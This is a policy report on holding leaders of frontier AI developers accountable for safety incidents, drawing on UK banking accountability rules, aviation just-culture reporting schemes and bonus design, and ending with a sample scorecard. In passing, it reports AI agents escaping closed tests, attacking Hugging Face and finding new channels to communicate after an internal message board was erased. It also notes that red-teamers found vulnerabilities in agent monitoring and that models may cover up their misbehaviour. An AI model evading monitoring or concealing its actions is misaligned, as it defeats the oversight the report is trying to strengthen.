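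The FCA banned Staley from senior roles in finance and fined him £1.8 million. He appealed to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, and lost in June 2025. According to Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), the Tribunal found that he knew the letter was inaccurate and had recklessly misled the regulator. He had broken the rules on acting with integrity, being open with regulators and disclosing what they would expect to know.

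*Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the judge cut Staley's fine by 40%, to about £1.1 million, because Barclays had refused to give him deferred shares. Barclays valued the bonuses and shares he lost at £17.8 million. The bank therefore withheld about 16 times the amount of the reduced fine, which it could do because it had not yet paid him the money.

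Abarca was fined a few weeks' income for a mistake that disrupted banking for 1.9 million people. Staley's letter didn't disrupt anyone's banking, but he was fined and banned, which ended his career in British finance. The fines are hard to compare because the two men's incomes were very different, but only Staley was banned. The regulators treated misleading them as much worse than failing to check something, which is right if they want people to report bad news.

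Even so, the threat did not deter Staley. The Tribunal found that he had no reason at the time to expect the emails to come out, according to Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management role* (2025). Global Relay's *FCA work in review* (2025) quotes Therese Chambers of the FCA as saying, "He hoped that the truth would never come to light."

The two regulators had already fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a colleague he had hired. Barclays also cut his bonus, but he kept his job.

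### What the banks told their regulator

In 2020 the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers about the regime, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% said it had improved their own working practices and those of their close colleagues.

The PRA's survey is open to bias because it asked people the PRA supervises whether that supervision works. The PRA acknowledged this and advised caution. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. This is a weaker criticism, because 120 firms would be enough if they had no reason to flatter the PRA, and surveying all 1,500 would not have made their answers franker.

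Staff have less reason to please the PRA. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks employees each year whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is mildly encouraging, but the mix of firms surveyed changed over those years, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

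Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they cut a responsible person's bonus, or about 80 a year. Employers do use malus and similar powers, then, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent. Most firms said they considered managers' responsibilities when setting their bonuses, but usually as one item on a long scorecard.

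Disciplinary reports were rarer still. In the first four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of 16 breaches of the conduct rules by senior managers, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts, or about one per 2,200 posts a year. The PRA called the number modest. Either senior managers very rarely break the rules, or firms seldom record it when they do.

Regulators were slow to impose penalties of their own. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and the 2020 evaluation, and the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, as Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports. But the first fine for breaking a conduct rule written specifically for senior managers, Abarca's, came seven years after the regime began, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*.

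None of this shows whether banks became safer. Every large British bank joined the regime on the same day, while capital rules were also getting stricter, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. Better evidence on personal liability comes from the 1870s. In a 2021 paper, Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England, who could lose their household's wealth if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected the wife's assets, but only for couples who married after the change. They found that banks run by the protected men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that followed.

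The comparison is persuasive because a banker's wedding date has little to do with his attitude to lending. It supports the idea that leaders take more care when their own money is at stake. But those bankers stood to lose the family home, a much larger loss than five and a half weeks' income.

### Experiments on bonus caps and malus

Researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics tested bonus rules in a laboratory. In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (2018), Harris, Mercieca and colleagues had volunteers make investment decisions for an imaginary bank. One group received a share of any profit and lost nothing if the investment lost money. A second had the same deal with a cap on the bonus, and a third could have money taken away after a loss (a malus). The first group took the most risk, and more than they would have with their own money,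 according to Central Banking's *BoE paper reports 'lab experiment' on banker bonuses*. The cap and the malus both made people more careful.

When the researchers then paid the bonus only for reaching a high target, the difference between the groups shrank a great deal. An invented example shows why. A banker who gets 10% of any profit can choose a safe investment that earns £40,000, or a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing £200,000.

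| Bonus rule | Her bonus from the safe investment | Her average bonus from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of profit | £4,000 | £10,000 |
| 10% of profit, capped at £6,000 | £4,000 | £3,000 |
| 10% of profit, minus 10% of any loss | £4,000 | £0 |
| Capped, and paid only if profit reaches £100,000 | £0 | £3,000 |
| With malus, and paid only if profit reaches £100,000 | £0 | £0 |

The cap and the malus each make the safe investment the better choice when there is no target. With the target, the safe investment pays her nothing, so she gambles under the cap and has no reason to prefer it under the malus.

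The researchers also found some evidence that a bonus cap made people put less effort into finding good projects. If real bankers responded the same way, they might screen loans less carefully, which could make the bank riskier (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, 2019).

A second experiment, by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, is more relevant to AI. Some of its 253 participants earned bonuses that depended on beating their peers. Those participants took more risk, and the cap and the malus did much less to restrain them. Paying the bonus only if the participant's team avoided a loss did help.

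Frontier developers compete to build the best model, so their leaders' rewards resemble pay that depends on beating rivals, even if their contracts don't mention rivals. On this evidence, adding malus to a bonus for launching first would achieve less than a board might hope. The board would do better to stop tying the bonus to beating competitors, or to make the whole leadership team's bonus depend on avoiding a serious failure, although a shared bonus can also discourage people from reporting problems.

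These results come from students (Jones, Reuters, for the second experiment) who played for small sums in a short session. They had no careers or reputations to protect, and they could not hide a loss from the experimenter. The experiments therefore test whether malus discourages risk-taking, but not whether it encourages concealment.

Data from real banks mostly show what happened to pay. From 2014, a rule capped bankers' bonuses at the size of their salary, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Bank of England staff studied six large British banks and found that the cap hadn't lowered total pay, because the banks raised salaries instead. They also found some evidence that deferral had raised total pay. A salary can't be withheld after an incident, so the cap left banks with less pay to use malus on. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) reports that no study has clearly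 identified how the cap affected individual bankers' risk-taking. Britain abolished the cap in October 2023.

### Paperwork, hiring and few penalties

Firms complain mainly about paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 consultation responses, in which large firms describe thousands of yearly assessments that add little, and several call the certificate a formality. They also had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary cover and small changes in reporting lines. The FCA estimates that compliance costs firms £434.5 million a year, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

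Most of the people the regime covers are not senior managers, and more than half of the savings the FCA now expects would come from abolishing certification. A frontier developer that wrote statements for a dozen leaders would avoid nearly all of that burden. It would still have to watch for defensiveness, since half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some blamed uncertainty about how much they had to document. More caution is partly the aim, but the time a leader spends documenting a decision might not improve it.

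Slow hiring has been easier to fix. The PRA cut its median time for deciding an application from 62 days to 28 within a year, according to its *PS12/26* (2026). In the 2020 survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made senior posts hard to fill. But several firms told the Treasury that personal accountability puts off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This might hurt AI developers more than banks, because the people they want can easily find a rival that demands less personal accountability.

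The third objection, that the regulators hardly penalise anyone, is the most serious. The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly to supervise, and that asking which senior manager is responsible for a problem gets the problem attention. About 70% of its supervisors said that the regime had helped them to hold individuals to account. This is plausible, since most people work harder on a task they are personally responsible for. But it is difficult to test, because a regime that works well and one that nobody fears would both lead to few penalties.

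The government and the regulators now want to halve the burden. A first set of changes took effect in April 2026 and mostly simplified forms and deadlines. On 22 October, the regulators proposed much larger ones:

- They would abolish the certification regime, though the PRA would keep some checks on integrity.
- Firms would only have to notify the regulators of some senior appointments, such as the head of internal audit, instead of waiting for approval.
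- Senior managers' statements would stay, but firms would no longer have to send in every revised version.
- Two catch-all categories of senior manager would disappear, including the one Abarca belonged to, as A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains. His responsibilities would pass to somebody else on the list.

The consultation closes in January 2027, and the larger changes need an Act of Parliament. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about appointments that no regulator has vetted. The FCA accepts that its plans could introduce risk and has asked for alternatives, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026).

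After ten years of these rules, the regulators propose to drop the annual certificates and many of the approvals, but keep the named senior manager and her duty to take reasonable steps. They have no proof that these two parts made banks safer, but they evidently consider them worth the money, and these parts are also the cheapest to copy.

### Australia ties the duty to pay

Australia introduced a similar regime for its largest banks in July 2018. Its successor, the Financial Accountability Regime, has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Leaders must act with honesty, care and diligence, be open with the regulators, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious problems in their area. Larger firms must also file a statement for each leader and a map showing who is accountable for what.

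Australia's rules on pay are stricter than Britain's in one respect. A firm must defer at least 40% of a leader's variable pay for at least four years, and its pay policy must require it to reduce that pay in proportion if she fails in her duties. A board that finds her in breach therefore can't just note it on a scorecard and pay her in full. Britain developed the duty and the bonus rules separately, and the PRA has admitted that its policies don't fully connect them.

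The weak point is that the board usually makes that finding. It may have appointed her, and "in proportion" leaves it a lot of freedom. Boards may not use their powers unprompted. Guerdon Associates' *Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?* (2019) reported that most of Australia's 100 largest listed companies already had malus in their executive pay plans but applied it only to a limited extent. It is too early to tell whether the new regime changes this.

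### What would work without a licence to remove?

Nobody needs a licence to run a frontier developer, and no AI regulator can bar a leader from the industry, but several parts of the financial regimes don't depend on that power. A board could already write a statement of responsibilities for each leader and include work that no department clearly owned in 2026, such as third-party evaluations. It could also add pay deferral, malus and the Australian rule on proportionate cuts to its executives' contracts.

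The "reasonable steps" standard would be harder to apply to AI developers, because it relies on a shared idea of what a competent person does. Banks have decades of records on losses and failed IT projects, and a regulator that compares hundreds of firms. AI developers have a few dozen documented incidents, most of them from the past year, so it would be hard to say with confidence what a reasonable research lead should have done about the alert of 27 June.

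A board can still recognise many failures of care without knowing the probability of a disaster. The PRA, for example, didn't need loss statistics to see that Abarca should have questioned a letter full of expectations. For closer calls, the board could list before a training run what it expects the leader to check, and judge her against that list afterwards.

A board could also adopt the burden of proof that Parliament rejected and ask the leader to show what steps she took. The case against this is weaker when a bonus is at stake than when she faces a public fine or ban. She would, however, start keeping records for her own defence. She would have less to prepare if the board asked about two or three decisions it picked afterwards, instead of asking for a file on everything.

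AI developers can't replicate a regulator's power to ban someone from the industry. If one developer dismisses a leader for hiding an incident, she could join a competitor the next month or raise money for her own company. British banks must tell each other about misconduct in references, and they must report disciplinary action to the regulators even if they settle with the departing executive. AI developers could agree to exchange references too, but each would be tempted to leave out incidents it hadn't already disclosed.

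Boards also have less power than regulators to obtain evidence. The decisive emails in Staley's case came from his years at JPMorgan, an earlier employer, and Barclays could not have searched them. A developer's board can read its own executives' work messages and its own models' transcripts, but if a partner ran the evaluation, the evidence may be on the partner's servers. The board would need a contractual right to inspect that evidence, agreed before any incident.

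## How does aviation hold leaders accountable without silencing those who report?

Regulators built their cases against Abarca and Staley largely from documents, but many dangerous mistakes in aviation leave none. If a pilot misreads an altitude and corrects the mistake in time, perhaps two people know, and both have reasons to keep quiet. Under a principle called just culture, pilots, controllers and mechanics who report their own honest mistakes therefore mostly escape punishment. One named executive at each company still answers for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control risks.

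### The executive who controls the money

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the worldwide standard for safety management in Annex 19 to its founding convention. The American version is Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations. Section 5.25 requires an airline to identify one accountable executive, regardless of their other duties. This executive must have final authority over the airline's operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety.

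Because the accountable executive controls money and staff, they can't blame someone else for a shortage of either. A safety director who asked for 20 more mechanics and didn't get them can blame whoever refused. At OpenAI, Sam Altman could be the accountable executive, but the head of safety systems couldn't, because she reports to a research vice-president.

The current text from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, also makes other managers responsible for finding hazards in their own areas and telling the accountable executive what needs to improve. The company must identify which levels of management can accept a safety risk, which is more precise than naming "OpenAI Leadership".

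Part 5 places its duties on the company, so the company is usually the one penalized for a breach. *Order 2150.3C* gives FAA staff a range of responses, from agreeing on a correction to legal enforcement. An airline can't fly without its certificate, so executives have good reason to take the FAA seriously even if it never fines them personally. India's regulator has gone further and acted against individual managers at IndiGo.

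### Which mistakes count as honest?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) made just culture part of European law. This principle protects people who acted and decided in keeping with their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, which Britain has kept, withdraws protection for wilful misconduct and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound professional failure. Each organisation must consult its staff representatives and then write its own rules for applying the principle.

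In its 2004 guidance on just culture, GAIN Working Group E distinguishes negligence from recklessness. A negligent controller misses a risk she should have seen, while a reckless one sees the risk and takes it anyway. The group recommends that employers discipline the reckless controller but not the negligent one. It also rejects basing punishment on how much damage followed, because nobody fully controls that.

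Some argue for punishing negligence as well, because fear makes people take more care. The usual reply is that people can't be deterred from taking a risk they haven't noticed, but fear might still make an air traffic controller check her screen more often. It would also make her less likely to tell anyone what she had missed.

The group suggests using a substitution test to decide individual cases. The employer asks colleagues with similar training and experience whether they would have acted differently, given what the person knew at the time. If they probably wouldn't have, there is little point in blaming that person. OpenAI could show a disguised version of the 27 June alert to other on-call engineers and see how many let the evaluation continue. It would have to disguise the alert well, because everyone at the company now knows what happened next.

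Regulators can fine senior bankers like Abarca for carelessness alone, but a Danish controller who reported their own equally careless mistake would probably face no penalty. This difference is defensible because a controller may have seconds to decide, whereas Abarca had weeks and could have asked others to check.

### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

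The FAA wanted to hear about such near misses but realised that its enforcement role would discourage pilots from trusting it, an admission quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA therefore pays NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has operated since April 1976.

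Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA a report. An analyst, often a current or retired pilot or a retired controller, reads it and removes anything that could identify the sender while keeping the useful details. If the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it. NASA also publishes some reports in a public database and a newsletter.

In return, the FAA promises not to use a report as evidence in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, according to its *AC 00-46F* (2021). If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still pursue the pilot, but it promises to waive the penalty if she meets certain conditions. According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must not have been found in violation during the previous five years, and she must have sent her report within 10 days. The waiver excludes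 cases that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

The waiver is narrower than full immunity. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, by a law firm, points out that the finding of a violation still stands. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline that discovers the mistake on its own can discipline the pilot. Even so, the scheme doesn't depend on altruism, because a pilot who suspects that radar recorded her mistake has a selfish reason to report it.

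NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846. More than half came from airline and air taxi pilots, but only 266 came from controllers and 260 from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Most reports evidently don't reveal an urgent hazard, but someone has to read them all to find the ones that do.

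### Denmark's protected reports

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports, so reporters lost their confidentiality. Christensen, who worked for the regulator, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

Controllers were also keeping quiet about losses of separation, when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. In 2000, the head of their association explained the problem on prime-time television. Parliament then voted unanimously for a new law, which took effect in August 2001. The law made reporting compulsory, set a fine for failing to report, and made it an offence to breach a reporter's confidentiality.

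The Danish scheme protects people from more than the American one does, as the terms in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) show.

| | NASA's system | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for licensed staff |
| Deadline for protection | 10 days | 72 hours |
| Protection from | FAA penalties | Prosecution and discipline at work |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |

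At Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators tell management the reporter's name only if the case involves gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the reporter's competence. If competence is in doubt, Naviair may retrain a controller or take her off some positions. This isn't meant as punishment, but it may feel much the same to her, so the protection is less complete than it sounds.

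In Denmark, pilots and controllers must each report incidents that the other caused. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller stays protected as long as she reports it too. These rules left people who reported with little risk of punishment and made unreported mistakes more likely to be discovered, so staying silent became riskier than reporting.

In the first year, Danish controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E. Much of the increase came from minor events that the new law required them to report, such as equipment failures and small deviations from procedure. Reported losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number stayed the same, controllers had previously reported at most about a third of them.

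Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper its government presented to ICAO. Nobody can tell how much of either increase came from the protection and how much from the threat of a fine. Naviair also set up an investigation department that shared its conclusions with the people who had filed reports, which may have helped. The halving of reports in the 1990s is clearer evidence that confidentiality matters, because Denmark lost the confidentiality without changing the rest.

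### More reports and fewer accidents

The new law mainly changed how often people admitted mistakes, so none of these figures shows that flying in Denmark became safer. Accidents in a small country are too rare to show whether it did. NASA concedes that no one can know what accidents its own system has prevented.

Denmark's figures for runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, come closer to showing a benefit. Reported cases involving private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The regulator had begun a campaign about runway incursions in autumn 2002, so perhaps pilots first became more willing to report them and then had fewer. Total reports averaged about 308 a month up to March 2007, which suggests that people had not stopped reporting in general, but private pilots might have tired of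 reporting this one mistake.

A falling count is just as hard to interpret in America. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports in its programme dropping from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation lists better weather, safer flying and less participation as possible reasons. An executive whose bonus depended on the count would have an incentive to credit safer flying.

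Legal protection doesn't produce complete reporting either. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe and found that 84% trusted their airline's just culture, yet 33% had at some point failed to report safety information or had reported less than they should. Among Australian pilots in an earlier study, 57% trusted their airline and 53% had under-reported. Reporting seems to be more complete where trust is higher, though the two groups differ in many other ways. In its review of the 2014 regulation, the European Commission found that reports had become more numerous and more complete, but that organisations had trouble putting just culture into practice.

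### Boeing's reporting channels

Boeing had already adopted the vocabulary of just culture when an expert panel examined the company in 2023 and early 2024. Congress ordered the review in a law passed after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) describes a disconnect on safety culture between senior managers and everyone else at the company.

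Boeing wanted employees to report problems through a programme called Speak Up, but many doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. This can work well when a manager is sympathetic, but the panel couldn't verify that the company recorded and resolved these concerns, and the reports didn't consistently enter Boeing's safety management system. The warning at OpenAI in May 2026 got lost in much the same way.

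A manager could also investigate a report from within her own chain of command, where she decided her staff's performance ratings, pay and promotions. Some employees told the panel that this made them hesitate to report. If the manager's bonus depends on having few incidents, she has both a motive and the means to discourage reports. The panel proposed an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust that nobody would retaliate.

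A similar conflict affected the roughly 1,000 Boeing employees who check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but still saw opportunities for retaliation through salaries and the ranking that determines who goes on unpaid leave first.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it can't say how many reports employees withheld. Its findings are still hard to dismiss, because the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*. Safety was already part of Boeing executives' bonus formula during these years, but that evidently hadn't persuaded staff that reporting was safe.

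### The warnings at IndiGo

The case of IndiGo, India's largest airline, shows how a regulator can hold named leaders accountable. New limits on pilots' working hours, meant to prevent fatigue, took effect in 2025, and the airline had not planned enough spare crew. Between 3 and 5 December it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to The Pioneer's *IndiGo fined INR 22.2 cr for December chaos*.

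India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), blamed IndiGo's mass flight disruptions on an overriding focus on getting the most out of crew and aircraft, according to Deccan Herald's *IndiGo fined Rs 22.2 crore by DGCA for mass flight disruptions* (2026). The regulator issued eight orders in January 2026. The table lists the action against each manager, as reported in *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026), a stock exchange filing by InterGlobe Aviation, which runs IndiGo.

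| Manager | Regulator's action |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Caution for inadequate oversight |
| Chief operating officer, the accountable manager | Warning for misjudging the effect of the winter schedule and the new limits |
| Senior vice-president for operations control | Warning, removal from operational duties and a bar on any accountable post at the airline |
| Three managers in flight operations and crew planning | Warnings |

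The harshest penalty went to the senior vice-president, who ranked below the accountable manager. The regulator may have had good reasons, since the senior vice-president ran the control centre. But if naming an accountable manager is supposed to keep blame from shifting to people lower in the hierarchy, it didn't work very well here.

The airline's fine was also small, at 222 million rupees (about $2.45 million), or 0.31% of a year's profit, though it was reportedly the largest the regulator had ever imposed (Travel Tomorrow, 2026). An aviation consultant quoted by Outlook Business saw nothing significant in the penalties beyond the minimum fine and some warnings.

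The order also included a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as it verifies that the airline has carried out reforms. This works a little like deferred pay. However, the IndiGo case is an example only of holding leaders accountable, because with 300,000 passengers stranded, the problem was obvious without a confidential report.

### Investigators who don't punish

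After a serious accident, aviation investigates the causes separately from who was to blame. Annex 13 to ICAO's convention makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. In America, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel people to hand over evidence, but it can't fine anyone or take away a licence. People suing for damages can't use its final report in court.

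An investigator needs a mechanic to explain why she skipped a step, but a mechanic who expects her answer to reach a prosecutor will ask for a lawyer. Moxon, writing for Flightglobal, reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blamed unwarranted prosecutions for a "don't get caught" culture with few reports and little improvement. Laursen (2026), in *How to set up a reporting system*, training slides for an ICAO workshop, adds that punishment brings closure without changing anyone's beliefs. A company that has found someone to blame can stop asking why the mistake was easy to make.

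People can still face consequences, because the FAA, an employer or a court can open a separate case using evidence it gathers itself. Adding a separate case costs more and takes longer than holding a single inquiry, and some victims will resent how much a witness can say without penalty. People in aviation accept these drawbacks because the next flight crew may need the information.

A board that based an executive's bonus directly on METR's or Redwood's interviews would combine the two inquiries. Engineers would know that a frank answer could reduce their boss's bonus, and she would know who had spoken. The board could instead use the facts that investigators publish, but not their interviews, and gather any further evidence itself.

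### Would it work at a frontier developer?

AI developers have no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood would examine, while an air accident investigator decides how far back to look. California can demand documents from OpenAI, but it is also suing the company, which gives OpenAI's lawyers good reason to keep answers short.

AI also has no obvious counterpart to NASA as a neutral host for reports. The European Commission and California both receive reports of AI incidents, but both can penalise developers. NIST, one of the federal agencies that asked for reports of near misses in October, mainly writes standards and could plausibly be a neutral host. AI needs some such channel because what happened before the TWA crash has already happened in AI. Anthropic checked its own transcripts only after OpenAI's public admission.

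AI incident reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, so a report about a confusing approach there could come from any of them. But perhaps only a dozen people know about a particular fault in an unreleased model, and a description detailed enough to be useful might reveal the company, the team and the author. The report would also contain trade secrets.

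Pilots mainly worry about losing a government licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. AI engineers have no licence, and their main fear is losing their jobs, as three OpenAI researchers did in October. The Danish model suits them better than the American one because it protects people who report from discipline by their employer as well as penalties from the state.

Aviation's definitions took decades to work out, but AI developers could copy the method fairly quickly. Controllers know when they have lost separation between aircraft because the rules set a minimum distance, often five nautical miles, and radar records the actual distance. Denmark gave each licensed group its own list of events to report. An event such as "an agent connected to the live internet from a closed test" would be about as easy to check as a loss of separation, while "the model acted deceptively" would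 be harder. Developers would probably still disagree about cases like the German wiki.

The biggest difference is that automated monitoring first detects many AI incidents. Software needs no immunity, but just culture still matters in AI because companies also need people to explain their decisions. Aviation records flight data automatically too, and Christensen lists these data alongside voluntary reports as a way to spot trouble early. A recording shows that an aircraft descended too soon, but seldom why the crew thought it was right.

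People also decide what a monitor looks for and what happens to its alerts. Under just culture, an Anthropic reviewer who admitted wrongly dismissing a flag on a training environment would keep her job and her bonus if equally qualified colleagues would have done the same under the same workload. The executive who decided how many reviewers to hire would have to explain that workload.

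## How could a developer design a review that rewards disclosure?

An executive is better off reporting an incident when an honest report would harm her less than the risk that somebody finds out later. A board can influence this by choosing what to score, how much the score counts, when to pay, who does the scoring and what to publish. Every option has a drawback, and some of the strictest make hiding an incident more attractive.

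A hypothetical research lead has a target bonus of $1 million, 40% of which depends on safety. The company holds back half of every bonus for four years, so after four years in the job she always has $2 million in withheld bonuses.

### A threshold or a weight?

The board can make a safety score one part of the executive's bonus, or it can pay no bonus unless she reaches a minimum score. If the score is one part of the bonus, each point out of 100 adds $4,000, and she can still make up for a bad safety year by beating her other goals.

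A threshold removes that option. If she needs 70 points to receive anything, no number of early releases will help her. But the $1 million then depends entirely on moving from 69 points to 70. If she has already failed by March, she also has no bonus left to lose that year and little reason to report what happens in April.

A threshold can also make it expensive to report an incident. Suppose one serious incident takes her score below 70. Reporting it costs her $1 million. If she hides it and somebody finds out, she loses the bonus and the $2 million outstanding, so reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. With the scorecard below, an honest report costs her at most $140,000, so reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above about 5%.

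A board can make not concealing incidents a condition of receiving any bonus, and weight everything else in the review. An executive who conceals an incident would get no bonus and lose her outstanding pay, while one who reports a terrible year would lose at most $400,000. Even an unlucky executive can meet the condition, because it requires only honesty.

The main drawback is that directors may be reluctant to take $3 million from a colleague, particularly if she only failed to look for incidents. They need a lesser finding of careless ignorance, under which she could lose the $400,000 that depends on safety.

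### A sample scorecard

The points and limits here are invented, and a board should try them on past incidents before it attaches money to them.

| Measure | Points | Full points | No points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training runs, evaluations and internal agents under monitoring | 20 | 100% | 80% or less |
| Time from event to detection | 20 | Within a day | More than a week |
| Time from detection to disclosure | 25 | Within three days | More than two weeks |
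| Corrective actions completed on time | 20 | All | Half or fewer |
| Safety-case claims later found false, out of 20 | 15 | No more than she predicted | Five or more |

The score doesn't include the number of incidents. If an incident took weeks to find, she could lose the 20 points for detection and, at worst, the 15 for false claims. Together, those 35 points account for the $140,000. The board bases the two timing measures on the slowest serious incident of the year, so a second late discovery doesn't lower those scores further. In a year without incidents, it uses staged escapes instead, so that an empty record doesn't automatically earn full points.

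An executive still has an incentive not to look for old incidents. If careless ignorance costs her $400,000 and honestly reporting an old incident costs her $140,000, she gains by looking only if the incident has more than a 35% chance of surfacing anyway. The board can strengthen her incentive to look by treating any incident her own search finds as detected on time. Reporting it would then cost her at most $60,000, so she would gain by looking whenever that chance is above 15%. Under that rule, an Anthropic executive would have had much less to lose by ordering the company's second search in August.

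The developer needs staff to stage the escapes, establish when each event began and test whether repairs worked. Those people could otherwise be doing safety work.

### The Hugging Face incident on the scorecard

The scores below are illustrative. There is no sign that OpenAI used such a scorecard, and public information doesn't show which leader each measure would have applied to.

| Measure | What is public | Score |
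|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations; the share for the whole company is unknown | Unknown |
| Event to detection | 11 days from the start of the attack to the alert of 19 July; 69 days from the agents' first messages to 20 July | 0 of 20 |
| Detection to disclosure | 1 day from 20 July; 24 days from the alert of 27 June | 25 or 0 of 25 |
| Corrective actions | An early repair failed; no list of actions and deadlines | Unknown |
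| False claims | Probably no safety case to check | 0 of 15 |

The 69 days start on 12 May, when the agents began using an internal message board, according to Not For Private Gain. The agents found another way to communicate three days after OpenAI erased the board, so an executive could have marked a failed repair as completed. The zero for false claims assumes that a leader without a safety case gets no points. Otherwise, she could do well by signing nothing.

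The total could be anything from 0 to 65 points, and 25 of those points, or $100,000, depend on what "detection" means. If it means the moment someone first records a warning, a research lead could lose money over an alert that nobody showed her. That is harsh, but it gives her a reason to make sure warnings reach her, and also to discourage staff from writing down vague suspicions.

Splitting the measure would help. The board could give 10 points for passing every first warning to its reviewer within a day, and 15 for telling the people affected within three days of understanding what happened. OpenAI would get the 15. Nobody outside the company can score the other 10 because, as Not For Private Gain points out, it isn't public whether the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier escapes.

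Public facts can't settle the threshold either. There is no evidence that a leader hid the attack on Hugging Face, but a board would have to ask who decided not to disclose the German wiki and when, and whether regulators already knew.

### How an executive could game it

| Measure | How to game it | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Leave awkward workloads off the list | Compare the list with records of what ran on the company's chips |
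| Event to detection | Date the event from the alert that caught it | Tamper-proof logs and unannounced staged escapes |
| Detection to disclosure | Call an incident "unconfirmed" for weeks, or disclose something too vague to use | Start the clock at the first record, and ask the recipients whether the notice was useful |
| Corrective actions | Split one hard repair into ten easy ones | Weight the actions by risk, and have outsiders retest them |
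| False claims | Write claims that can hardly fail | Let an assessor choose the claims before the run |

Even an honest monitoring figure of 100% can mislead, because the monitoring system itself may have vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new ones. A board could pay for such an exercise every year and lower the monitoring score for each serious vulnerability found. METR also warned that month that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. If they do, the logs will need protection from the models as well as from the executive.

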